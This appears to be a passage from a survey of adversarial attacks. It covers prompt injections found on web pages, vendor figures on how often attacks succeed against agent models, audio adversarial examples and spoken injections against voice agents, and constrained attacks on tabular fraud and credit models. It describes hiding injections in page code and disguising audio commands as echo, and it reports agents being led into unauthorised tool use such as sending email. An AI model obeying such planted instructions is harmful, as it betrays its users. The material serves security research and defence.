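
The researchers searched the 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches, many of which came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. They also took examples from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. In total, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of these, 12,075 came from the 1.2 billion URLs, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million.

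Most of the injections were near-copies of each other. The researchers grouped them by wording into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of cases. The most common, with 3,504 instances, was an instruction to return random numbers instead of doing the task. Another appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, which suggests that many operators had copied the same configuration.

The search method may exaggerate this uniformity. Searching for phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions will mainly find injections that use such phrases, and 99% of the confirmed cases tried to replace the model's task directly. Keyword search also misses unusual wordings, most other languages, instructions inside images, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents, so the counts are minimums.

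The researchers classified the injections by purpose, and one injection could have several.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Make the model produce nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted text |
| Detection of AI agents | 3,096 | Make an automated visitor give itself away |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace the task for no evident reason |
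| Reputation | 1,521 | Promote a product, source or job candidate |
| Data theft | 13 | Obtain secrets or hidden instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive injections as offensive, and those used for data protection or detection as defensive. Many hosts had both kinds. Disruptive injections appeared on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data-protecting ones on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts had both. Site operators had placed about four in five of the injections found in Common Crawl, and an operator who feeds nonsense to a program that copies their pages without permission may well regard it as self-defence.

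Visitors to these pages would rarely notice the injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in its code. Among the rest, the most common way to hide text was to make it nearly the same colour as the background. Many injections also stayed up for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection in that copy.

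The researchers tested 100 of the injections, each worded differently, by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. An injection succeeded if the model followed it instead of summarising the page, which happened in 81 trials (1.6%).

Models complied most often, 3.9% of the time, when software had reduced the page to plain text. The rate was 1.1% for the page's HTML code, 1.1% for a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% for the server's complete response. Small models complied 8.0% of the time on plain text, the highest rate for any group. Plain text lacks clues that an instruction was never meant for human readers, such as code that hides a sentence from view.

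Some of that fall is due to errors. About 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the complete-response trials failed because some pages were too long for the model. Among the trials that produced an answer, compliance was roughly 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for complete responses, still well below the rate for plain text.

Closed commercial models followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials and pointed it out in 25%. These results are reassuring but come from a mild test. The models were summarising a page and could not send an email or spend money, and most of the injections were fixed text not tailored to a particular model. Khodayari and colleagues caution that a complete agent could be more or less susceptible.

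### Signs of malicious use

*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search by Google of several Common Crawl snapshots, each containing two to three billion pages. The researchers matched known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent behind each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finished loading. A smaller number of injections were malicious and aimed to steal data or delete the user's files.

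The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google judged the attacks unsophisticated. It saw few of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

The 32% is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the number of cases behind it. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, one host accounted for 1,262 injections, so a single operator adopting a template could noticeably raise such totals.

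The security company Forcepoint also found injections on live websites. Its researchers saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They may be right, but shared templates are weak evidence of organised crime, because site owners trying to keep AI agents away copy templates too. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

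*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an injection to extract data without any action by the user. Researchers showed that this theft was possible, but their work does not establish that criminals carried it out.

Google expects criminals to take more interest in hijacking AI systems. Such attacks used to bring little reward because the systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. Agents are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can also use agents to carry out attacks more cheaply. This is a forecast, but it gives a reason not to judge later injections by the crude ones of early 2026.

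### What published success rates count

Developers now publish injection success rates for their agents, but these rates measure different things. Some are the share of individual attempts that succeed. Others are the chance of at least one success in a series of attempts, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

In results published in February 2026, the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with the number of attempts and the environment. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts.

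The success rate reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, whereas success would have been practically certain if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance. Attacks must therefore have failed on every attempt in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Evaluators have to measure the success rate over many attempts directly, because calculating it from the single-attempt rate gives the wrong answer.

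The success rate that matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one company's files may try repeatedly, so the relevant rate is the chance that at least one attempt works. An attacker who sends the same email to 100,000 inboxes read by agents needs only one attempt at each. If 0.1% of those attempts succeed, about 100 agents would comply.

Anthropic reports results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that people wrote in public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. The most robust model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a success rate for attackers of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others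 were between 24% and 53%.

Gray Swan ran those tests, but Anthropic published the comparison. The models did not all run under the same conditions. The Claude models had their general safety classifiers switched on, and other developers' public services may also have had extra protection.

The score also depends on which attacks are in the set. In July 2026 The Decoder reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5. By September Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%. Other aspects of the testing had also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

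The Fable 5.1 card also includes tests against Shade, an attack program that Gray Swan trained on the same scenarios it later used for testing. The first three rows below give those results, and the last row comes from a separate test of agents that browse the web.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | With injection safeguards | Scenarios with any success | With injection safeguards |
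|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, and the main change between them was a better attacker. Without injection safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, an even larger effect. The first figure therefore depended heavily on the attacker, not only on the model.

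Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because real attackers usually cannot practise on the system they want to attack, and repeated attempts may get them detected. This is a reasonable caveat about the high rates, but it also applies to the lower ones, because the earlier attacker had practised on the test scenarios too.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that passes requests related to hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attack, because the classifier could have diverted the most aggressive attacks. For a user whose agent leaks a password, the harm is the same whichever model was responsible.

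The zero success rate for browsing comes from an easier test. It used transfer attacks, which professional testers developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried on newer ones. An adaptive attacker might do better. An earlier Anthropic test of browsing agents used an adaptive attacker, with 100 attempts per environment, and found a success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with safeguards. The fall from 1.4% to zero therefore reflects both better defences and a change in the attack.

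Newer models are not always more robust. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

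OpenAI publishes a robustness score, where higher is better. According to Cross, it reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. The first score implies a failure rate of about 2.9%, but comparing that with Anthropic's rates would be meaningless without knowing how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacks were adaptive.

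### Research agents and the live web

Deep research agents may read hundreds of web pages to answer one question and then write a report with citations. Anyone who can publish or edit one of those pages may be able to influence the report. In their November 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues classified 34 studies on the security of these agents and other AI search systems by where the testing took place. Nineteen used simulated or offline collections of pages, four inserted test material into real search results, and 11 used the live web.

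None of the 34 studies planted misleading material for a commercial deep research product and followed its effect through to the finished report. Nine concerned deep research systems specifically, and four of those used the live web, but they examined jailbreaks, safety filters, invented references and information leaking through network traffic. Even a "live web" test can be fairly limited. The survey counts the measurement by Khodayari and colleagues as one, although their trials did not involve a working agent.

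The gap exists for a good reason, since planting false material for a commercial product could mislead its real users. The survey also excluded company blogs and news reports, so it would have missed tests that developers described only there. Fourteen of the studies evaluated a defence, but almost none of them tried an attack designed specifically to defeat it, which is harder to excuse.

The survey describes one study, WARP, that came fairly close to the missing test. Its researchers changed about 13 words on a single user-written page, of the kind found on forums, and ran three open research systems in a simulation. The systems retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. For OpenAI's and Google's commercial products, the researchers analysed only which pages the products retrieved and cited.

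The altered words supplied bad information rather than an instruction, and left the model to draw the conclusion, as did the flawed arguments that misled the commercial model Jev. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages does not protect against this, because a research agent is supposed to base its conclusions on the content of those pages.

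## Speech: changes that people do not notice and that survive the air

Sound, like pixel values but unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts, so gradient-based attacks work on speech recognisers much as they do on image classifiers. The hard part is getting the altered sound to the model intact. A voice assistant receives whatever reaches its microphone, and a change calculated for a digital file may no longer work after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a phone connection.

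### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that trace the air pressure at the microphone. Carlini and Wagner explain in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) that the recogniser DeepSpeech cuts this list into 50 frames per second and works out how strong each frequency is in each frame. For every frame, a neural network then gives a probability to each letter, a space and a "blank" that stands for no letter.

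One spoken letter may last several frames, so the recogniser merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. The frames h, h, e, l, l, blank, l, o become "hello", with the blank keeping the two l's apart. Many sequences of frames reduce to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose the recogniser assigns "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4 in each of two frames. The transcript "a" can come from a-a, a-blank or blank-a, so its probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. The CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training reduces it for the correct transcript.

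Newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper generate the text piece by piece and use the surrounding words as context. The usual measure of accuracy for all of them is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N} \times 100\%.$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a recogniser turns "switch off the kitchen light" into "switch on the kitchen", it has substituted one of the five words and deleted another, so the rate is 40%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough words.

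The word error rate measures disruption, which is not always what the attacker wants. Changing "off" to "on" in a five-word command produces an error rate of only 20% but reverses the command's meaning. Researchers studying targeted attacks, which aim to produce a particular transcript, therefore usually count exact matches.

### Four attacks that are often confused

Some attacks use sounds that people hear as noise but a recogniser transcribes as a command. *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) played such sounds through the air to Google Now and Siri (cited as an example in Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, 2026). Other attacks slightly alter ordinary speech, so that a listener hears the original sentence but the recogniser outputs a different one. Both kinds work because the learned model connects sounds with words in ways that people do not.

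Ultrasonic attacks exploit the microphone. DolphinAttack (2017) shifted a spoken command to frequencies too high for humans to hear. A microphone does not respond in exact proportion to the sound reaching it, and this distortion recreates the command at audible frequencies inside the device. The recogniser then transcribes it correctly, so making the model more robust would not help. EarArray, a defence from 2021, instead detects the attack by using several microphones to measure how the sound fades, since ultrasound fades faster than audible sound. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) applies a similar attack to newer systems, using near-ultrasonic sound to jailbreak language models that take spoken input.

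The fourth attack is to imitate someone's voice to pass an identity check. A speaker verification model compares a caller's voice with a stored sample, and an impostor might play it a recording or a synthetic copy of the right voice. If the copy is good, the voices do match, and the mistake is to treat a voice as proof of identity. An attacker can also add a calculated change to another person's speech so that the model confuses the two speakers, which does exploit the learned model. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes earlier attacks of this kind that worked on commercial speech services and voice assistants. One of them, QFA2SR, was a transfer attack that needed no queries to the target.

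### Choosing the transcript

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that a small change could make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose. For a recording $x$ and a chosen transcript $t$, they looked for a change $d$ that solves

$$\min_{d}\; \|d\|_2^2 + c\,L(x+d,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{dB}(d) - \mathrm{dB}(x) \le \tau.$$

$L$ is the CTC loss for the chosen transcript, so reducing it makes that transcript more likely. The first term keeps the added sound quiet, $c$ balances the two aims, and $\tau$ limits how loud the added sound can be relative to the recording. The only difference from training is that the network stays fixed and the sound changes.

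Carlini and Wagner tried ten wrong transcripts for each of 100 recordings, and the model produced exactly the transcript they wanted every time. On average, the added sound peaked 31 decibels below the recording's peak, at about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. They compare this to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. Added sound more than 45 decibels below the peak was enough to make the model transcribe speech as silence, but making it transcribe classical music as a sentence took louder sound, about 20 decibels below the peak.

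On DeepSpeech, a single step along the gradient could spoil a transcript but not produce a chosen one. The loss fell at first and then levelled off, so the attack had to recalculate its direction many times. These results also count against the simplest explanation of adversarial examples, which Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed for images. They argued that networks are nearly linear, in which case one step should be enough.

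The attack assumed full knowledge of the model and fed it the audio file directly. Random noise too faint to affect normal transcription could undo it. Carlini and Wagner could make the change withstand such noise by making it about 10 decibels louder, or withstand MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder, but none of their examples worked when played aloud.

### What listeners notice

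A limit on loudness is a poor guide to what people hear. A faint hiss is obvious in a pause, whereas a much stronger sound can disappear behind a loud one of similar pitch. Psychologists call this auditory masking. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used a standard model of it to calculate, for each moment and frequency, the level below which the original recording would hide an added sound. They then replaced the penalty on loudness with

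$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{\,p_d(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\,\},$$

where $p_d(k)$ is the level of the change at frequency $k$, $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold, and $K$ is the number of frequencies. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a change of 35 adds nothing to the penalty and a change of 46 adds 6.

The masked attack made Lingvo, a Google speech recogniser, output the attackers' chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings tested. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

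Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online to listen with headphones. When asked whether a single recording contained any noise, listeners said yes for 23% of the masked attacks and 19% of the clean recordings, a difference that was not significant. For the 2018 attack, they said yes 66% of the time. Listeners did notice some difference when they compared versions directly. They said the clean version sounded more natural than the masked one 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They judged the masked and clean versions identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for two copies of the same file. A real victim usually hears only the altered recording, and so would probably notice nothing.

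### From the file to the room

When a loudspeaker plays a recording, walls reflect delayed copies of it, the loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, other sounds mix in, and the signal fades with distance. Calls and messaging apps also compress the audio. Recognisers cope with much of this because speech contains many clues to each word, but an adversarial change depends on finer detail. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, the Lingvo recogniser's word error rate on clean speech rose from about 4% to 15%, while the masked attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

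Researchers have responded by designing the change to work in many simulated rooms at once. Qin and colleagues' version succeeded for 63% to 65% of their chosen sentences in simulated rooms that they had not used to design it. Adding masking reduced that to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, against 6% for clean speech in the same test. They had one attack that listeners missed and another that worked despite echo, but none that did both. They did not test with a real loudspeaker.

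Other attacks worked over the air but made more audible changes. Qin and colleagues report that CommanderSong, from 2018, changed the original sound considerably. Another attack from that year worked on phrases of two or three words, and in one case the added sound was louder than the original. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi built masking and simulated echo into the attack from the start and tested it in simulation, over the air and on human listeners.

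In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) considers even successful over-the-air attacks too noticeable. He attacked wav2vec 2.0, an open recogniser, using a portable loudspeaker and a laptop's microphone, and tested no commercial product. He prepared the sound in more than 700 simulated rooms. None of ten playbacks gave the chosen transcript without masking, but four of ten did with some masking, and the word error rate relative to that transcript fell from 44% to 9%.

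Protopopov had expected masking to weaken the attack, but the masked version succeeded four times out of ten and the other version never did. This is weak evidence, particularly as each test replayed a single recording. The improvement may also be due to extra computation, since the masked version took 11.5 hours to compute and the other took one. People still heard the change as noise. Stronger masking might have hidden it, but the computation grew so quickly that he stopped.

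*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) also reports that preparing noise for playback made it more effective. The researchers attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open language model that accepts sound, by playing noise through an ordinary laptop's loudspeaker. The noise never worked when they prepared it without simulated distortions, and worked at least 70% of the time when they used the most effective distortions.

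### Attacking speech as it happens

Someone who wants to disrupt a live conversation has another problem, because the speaker has moved on by the time a change has been calculated. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used a system that listened to the start of a sentence, predicted the following words with a language model, and produced a sound to cover the next three seconds. The speech carried 100 times as much energy as the added sound.

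The attack raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%, about three times what the best earlier live attack achieved. But that figure assumes the sound is ready as soon as the system stops listening, and the system needed 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. Across the eight settings with a delay of half a second or one second, the error rate averaged about 18%. A version that used only the sound heard so far, and no text, averaged about 16% in the same settings, so the language model adds little when delays are realistic.

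It is also unclear whether the predicted words help because they are correct. When Xie and colleagues replaced them with a transcript of what the speaker said next, the attack usually became weaker. Having some text helped the attack, but the text did not have to match the speech.

The attack transferred to HuBERT, a recogniser similar to wav2vec, with error rates of up to 19%. It had almost no effect on Whisper, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged stretch of sound. They ran every test on files, without a loudspeaker or any deployed product.

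### Cleaning the sound first

Two common defences are adversarial training and trying to remove adversarial changes before the recogniser receives the audio, for example by compressing it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested both on Whisper-small, an open model, using English recordings. They tried older attacks and a new one that alters a representation of the speech computed by a separate model, then rebuilds the whole recording from it, rather than adding a sound to the recording. The attack limits how much the representation changes, not how much the sound changes, so listeners may notice the difference. The table gives word error rates, so higher figures mean a more effective attack.

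| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Cleaning by a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Sound that silences Whisper | 99.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Standard gradient attack | 61.1% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Gradient attack built to transfer | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Rebuilt speech | 75.4% | 71.3% | 70.9% |

Both defences work well against the older attacks, which add a sound to the recording, but hardly at all against rebuilt speech. The low figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Liao and colleagues prepared every attack on the undefended model and so tested no adaptive attacks.

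*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests neural audio codecs as a defence against attacks on speech recognition. A neural audio codec is a learned compressor that represents each moment of sound with the closest entries from fixed lists, so it discards detail that the lists cannot express. Under an attack designed without accounting for the codec, Whisper's word error rate was 38.5% with no defence and between 9% and 11% with any one of three neural codecs. Two conventional compressors, MP3 and Opus, reduced it only to about 19%.

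The codec's choice of the closest entry has no gradient for an attack to follow, so the standard adaptive attack calculates the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged. Under this attack, Whisper's error rate with the codecs was only about 7%, even with a larger permitted change, because the attack was making little progress. A better approximation of the codec's choices produced substantially more errors and largely removed the advantage of the compression settings that had looked best. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem, known as obfuscated gradients, in image defences. The speech results also show that an attack can be adaptive and still be too weak to test a defence. All of these tests used audio files and were run on open models.

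Roh and colleagues used a codec to build their attack. *Attacker's Noise* had described neural codecs as "the most effective defense" because compression removed the noise its attack relied on. But a codec has to preserve the features of speech it treats as important. Roh and colleagues made their changes in the codec's compressed description of the sound, so that later compression would tend to keep them.

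The researchers targeted three language models that accept audio, in simulated versions of a bank's phone agent, a system that screens job interviews and a checker for uploaded music. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen words. After Opus compression at moderate quality, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average, while an otherwise similar attack on the raw sound never exceeded 26%. It also survived MP3 compression, which it was not designed for. The attacker needed full access to the target model, and the researchers attacked no real bank, employer or music service. They also did not test playback through loudspeakers, which is reasonable for uploads and internet calls, where the sound may never travel through the air.

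### Models that take spoken instructions

A speech recogniser only produces a transcript, but an audio language model takes in sound directly and may act on it, so it can be exposed to prompt injection through sound. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can alter a recording, such as a meeting or a song, but does not know what the user will ask about it. The attack disguises the change as echo. On user requests it had not been prepared for, its average success rates across 13 open models ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour.

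The researchers also sent altered recordings to commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. Attacks meant to make an agent use a tool without permission, such as sending an email, succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent and 65% and 41% of the time on two from Mistral. The recordings had already worked on an open model of the same family, so these rates measure how well successful attacks transferred, not how often a new attempt would work. The researchers reached the agents through their programming interfaces and supplied the tools themselves. They did not test phones or smart speakers.

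Chen and colleagues used automatic measures of sound quality, not human listeners, to assess how noticeable the change was. They compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had echo added, so the scores leave out the echo, which is the most audible part of the change. Listeners might accept the echo as natural, but establishing that would require a listening test.

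Adding a warning about injections to the model's instructions made little difference to most of the attacks. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal cases. The best defence compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request, and detected 93% of attacks. Detection fell to 69% against an adaptive attack that drew less attention to the recording, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. One model had the simpler protection of often asking the user to confirm before it sent an email.

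In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker near the user who plays a command while the user is speaking. They compared ten ways of delivering the command, including ultrasound, speech distorted to resemble noise, and ordinary speech in a dialect or foreign language. In a simulated environment that recorded which tools an agent tried to use, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected command 69.1% of the time on average.

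That average combines very different weaknesses. When a model obeys a clear command in a language the user does not speak, it recognises the speech correctly but accepts instructions from the wrong person. Making the recogniser more robust would not fix this, and might help the attacker by making faint or distorted commands easier to recognise.

Liu and colleagues also tried selected attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with human volunteers. The attacks worked, and the volunteers found some of the commands hard to notice or understand. The researchers caution that the results of their physical tests apply only to the devices and surroundings they used. Their proposed defence separates overlapping sounds and checks whether all the instructions come from the same speaker. It detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy but raised more false alarms where several people were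 talking.

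## Tabular data: changes that are possible and worth their cost

Lenders, insurers and payment companies base many automated decisions on tables. Each row is a record, such as a loan application or a card payment, and each column is a feature. Anyone can alter a record by typing a different number into a form, but it is harder to produce an altered record that could exist, and doing so may cost more than it earns.

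### Valid records

The columns of a table hold different kinds of data. A payment record may contain an amount, a card type and a customer's age. A change of 0.1 means something different for the amount and the age, and it has no meaning for the card type. A loan applicant can choose how much to borrow but cannot edit a credit bureau's files. Lenders also compute some columns from others, for example by dividing debt by income, and applicants may not know these columns exist.

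Changes to tabular data also don't have to fool a human eye in the way that changes to a photograph do. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether raising a payment from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. They argue that the question is often meaningless and may not matter anyway. A fraudster who gets $2,000 past a detector instead of $200 profits even though the change is obvious. Staff do review some records by hand, but they look for things that make no sense and have no original version to compare with.

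Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, therefore add a condition to the usual definition of an attack:

$$\max_{d}\; L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\| \le e \;\text{ and }\; x+d \in V.$$

As before, $L$ measures the model's error and $e$ limits the size of the change. Four types of rule define $V$, the set of valid records. Some columns cannot change, some have a minimum or maximum, and some accept only whole numbers or fixed categories. The fourth type links columns. For instance, in a table describing web addresses, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. An attack that breaks any rule counts as a failure, because ordinary software can reject the record before the model scores it.

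### Deception and honest improvement

Suppose an applicant owes 12,000 and earns 40,000 a year, so the debt-to-income ratio is 0.30. The lender's model rejects the application but would accept one with a ratio of 0.24. An attack borrowed from image research might change the ratio to 0.24 but leave the debt and income as they were. A simple check would catch the mismatch.

If the applicant repays 2,400 of the debt, the ratio really is 0.24 and the record is valid. The change costs the applicant 2,400. It may also make the applicant a better risk, in which case the model's new output is correct and there has been no deception.

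Claiming an income of 50,000 would also give a ratio of 0.24, and the record would be just as consistent. But the applicant would be no more able to repay than before, so approving the loan on that basis would be a mistake. The validity rules cannot distinguish these two cases, which differ in whether the applicant's true risk has changed along with the record.

Kireev and colleagues argue that any feasible and affordable change that gets attackers what they want is a threat, even if it changes the true label. This is convincing for payment fraud, because a stolen card is still stolen whichever phone the thief uses. It is less convincing for credit, where an applicant who pays off debts to win approval has done what the lender wants. Researchers in "strategic classification" study people who adjust their records in response to a model, but do not treat them as adversaries.

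Experiments on old loan data can't show whether a change to an application only fools the model or also makes the loan safer. The label records whether the original borrower repaid the original loan, so nobody knows whether a borrower with a smaller loan or a higher income would have repaid. Published success rates for attacks on credit models therefore probably include some changes that would have made the loan safer.

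### A budget in money

The spam researchers of 2004 and 2005 had already weighed each change by what it cost the spammer, but most later work measured distance instead. Kireev and colleagues returned to costs. In their first threat model, the attacker looks for a valid record $x'$ that changes the model's answer and satisfies

$$c(x, x') \le B,$$

where $c$ is the cost of turning the original record into the new one and $B$ is the attacker's budget. The total is the sum of the costs of changing each column, and raising a value may cost more than lowering it.

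A fixed budget ignores what the attacker stands to gain. The second threat model requires a profit of at least $\tau$:

$$g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau.$$

Here $g$ is the gain from a successful attack. If an attacker has to buy another card for $20 to disguise a payment, doing so is worthwhile for a $200 payment but not for a $15 one. A fixed budget of $30 would allow the purchase in both cases.

The researchers tested their attack on public data about Twitter bots, online payments and home-loan applications. The attack queried the model for its score and looked for changes that moved the score most relative to their cost. On the payment data, averaged over three types of model, it overturned 45% of correct answers with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. On the Twitter data, it overturned 87% with no limit but only 22% when each attack could cost no more than it earned, so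 most of the possible attacks were not worth making at the prices the researchers assumed.

Those prices are hypothetical, and some of the profits depend heavily on them. A successful attack on one neural network for payments earned $125 on average. The average for home loans was between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as gain, as if the borrower never intended to repay any of it. The costs also leave out queries. Finding one adversarial record can take thousands of queries, and on a live payment system each might be a transaction that the bank can see.

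Adversarial training can use the same budgets. On the home-loan data, training against a fixed budget raised the attacker's profit against some models. Giving each record a budget based on its value worked better. Even when the defender tolerated profits of up to $1 million, this cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

A much simpler defence is to ignore every column that the attacker can change. On the Twitter data, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so there was almost no reason to try anything more complicated. On payments it lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on home loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing. A more complicated defence is only worthwhile if it is more accurate than this one. The simple defence depends on the defender correctly listing the columns an attacker can change.

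### Attacks that obey the rules

For simplicity, Kireev and colleagues avoided columns that depend on each other. The attacks in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* handle such columns but measure changes by distance rather than money.

The first, CAPGD, follows the gradient like an attack on images, but subtracts a penalty that grows with how badly the record breaks the rules. It also repairs computed columns after each step. In the loan example, if a step lowered only the ratio, the repair would set it back to 0.30, so the attack can make progress only by changing the debt or the income.

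For one neural network that detects phishing addresses, an older gradient attack with rules only reduced accuracy on phishing examples from 93.6% to 91.9%, while CAPGD reduced it to 10.9%. But CAPGD had no effect on any of five neural networks trained on network traffic data with 360 rules.

The second attack, CAA, first runs CAPGD and then tries a slower, gradient-free search on the records where CAPGD failed. The search keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to fooling the model with a small, valid change. On the traffic data, CAPGD alone did not lower one network's accuracy from 96%, but CAA cut it to zero.

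*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to compare more than 200 models on five public datasets. The table shows the range of robust accuracy across five neural network designs trained without synthetic data.

| Records under attack | Columns | Linking rules | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 0–95.3% | 0.2–97.1% |
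| Unpaid loans | 28 | 9 | 0–53.6% | 0–70.3% |
| Malicious programs | 24,222 | 7 | 93–97% | 92–99% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 8.9–58.0% | 56.2–91.8% |
| Intensive-care deaths | 186 | 31 | 5.3–60.9% | 45.2–66.6% |

Accuracy without an attack predicted robustness poorly. On the loan data, the five networks with ordinary training correctly identified between 66.4% and 69.5% of unpaid loans without an attack, but between zero and 53.6% under attack. For models with ordinary training, robustness to attacks that ignored the rules was also unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them.

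Adversarial training usually helped, but it sometimes ruined the model. One network trained this way on the loan data identified none of the unpaid loans, even without an attack.

These percentages cover only one class in each dataset, such as the loans that borrowers did not repay. A model that rejected every applicant would have 100% robust accuracy, so readers also need to know how many good applicants a model turns away. For the intensive-care data, it is not clear who would want to make a dying patient look likely to survive, so that test measures a model's instability more than its security.

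### Tree ensembles

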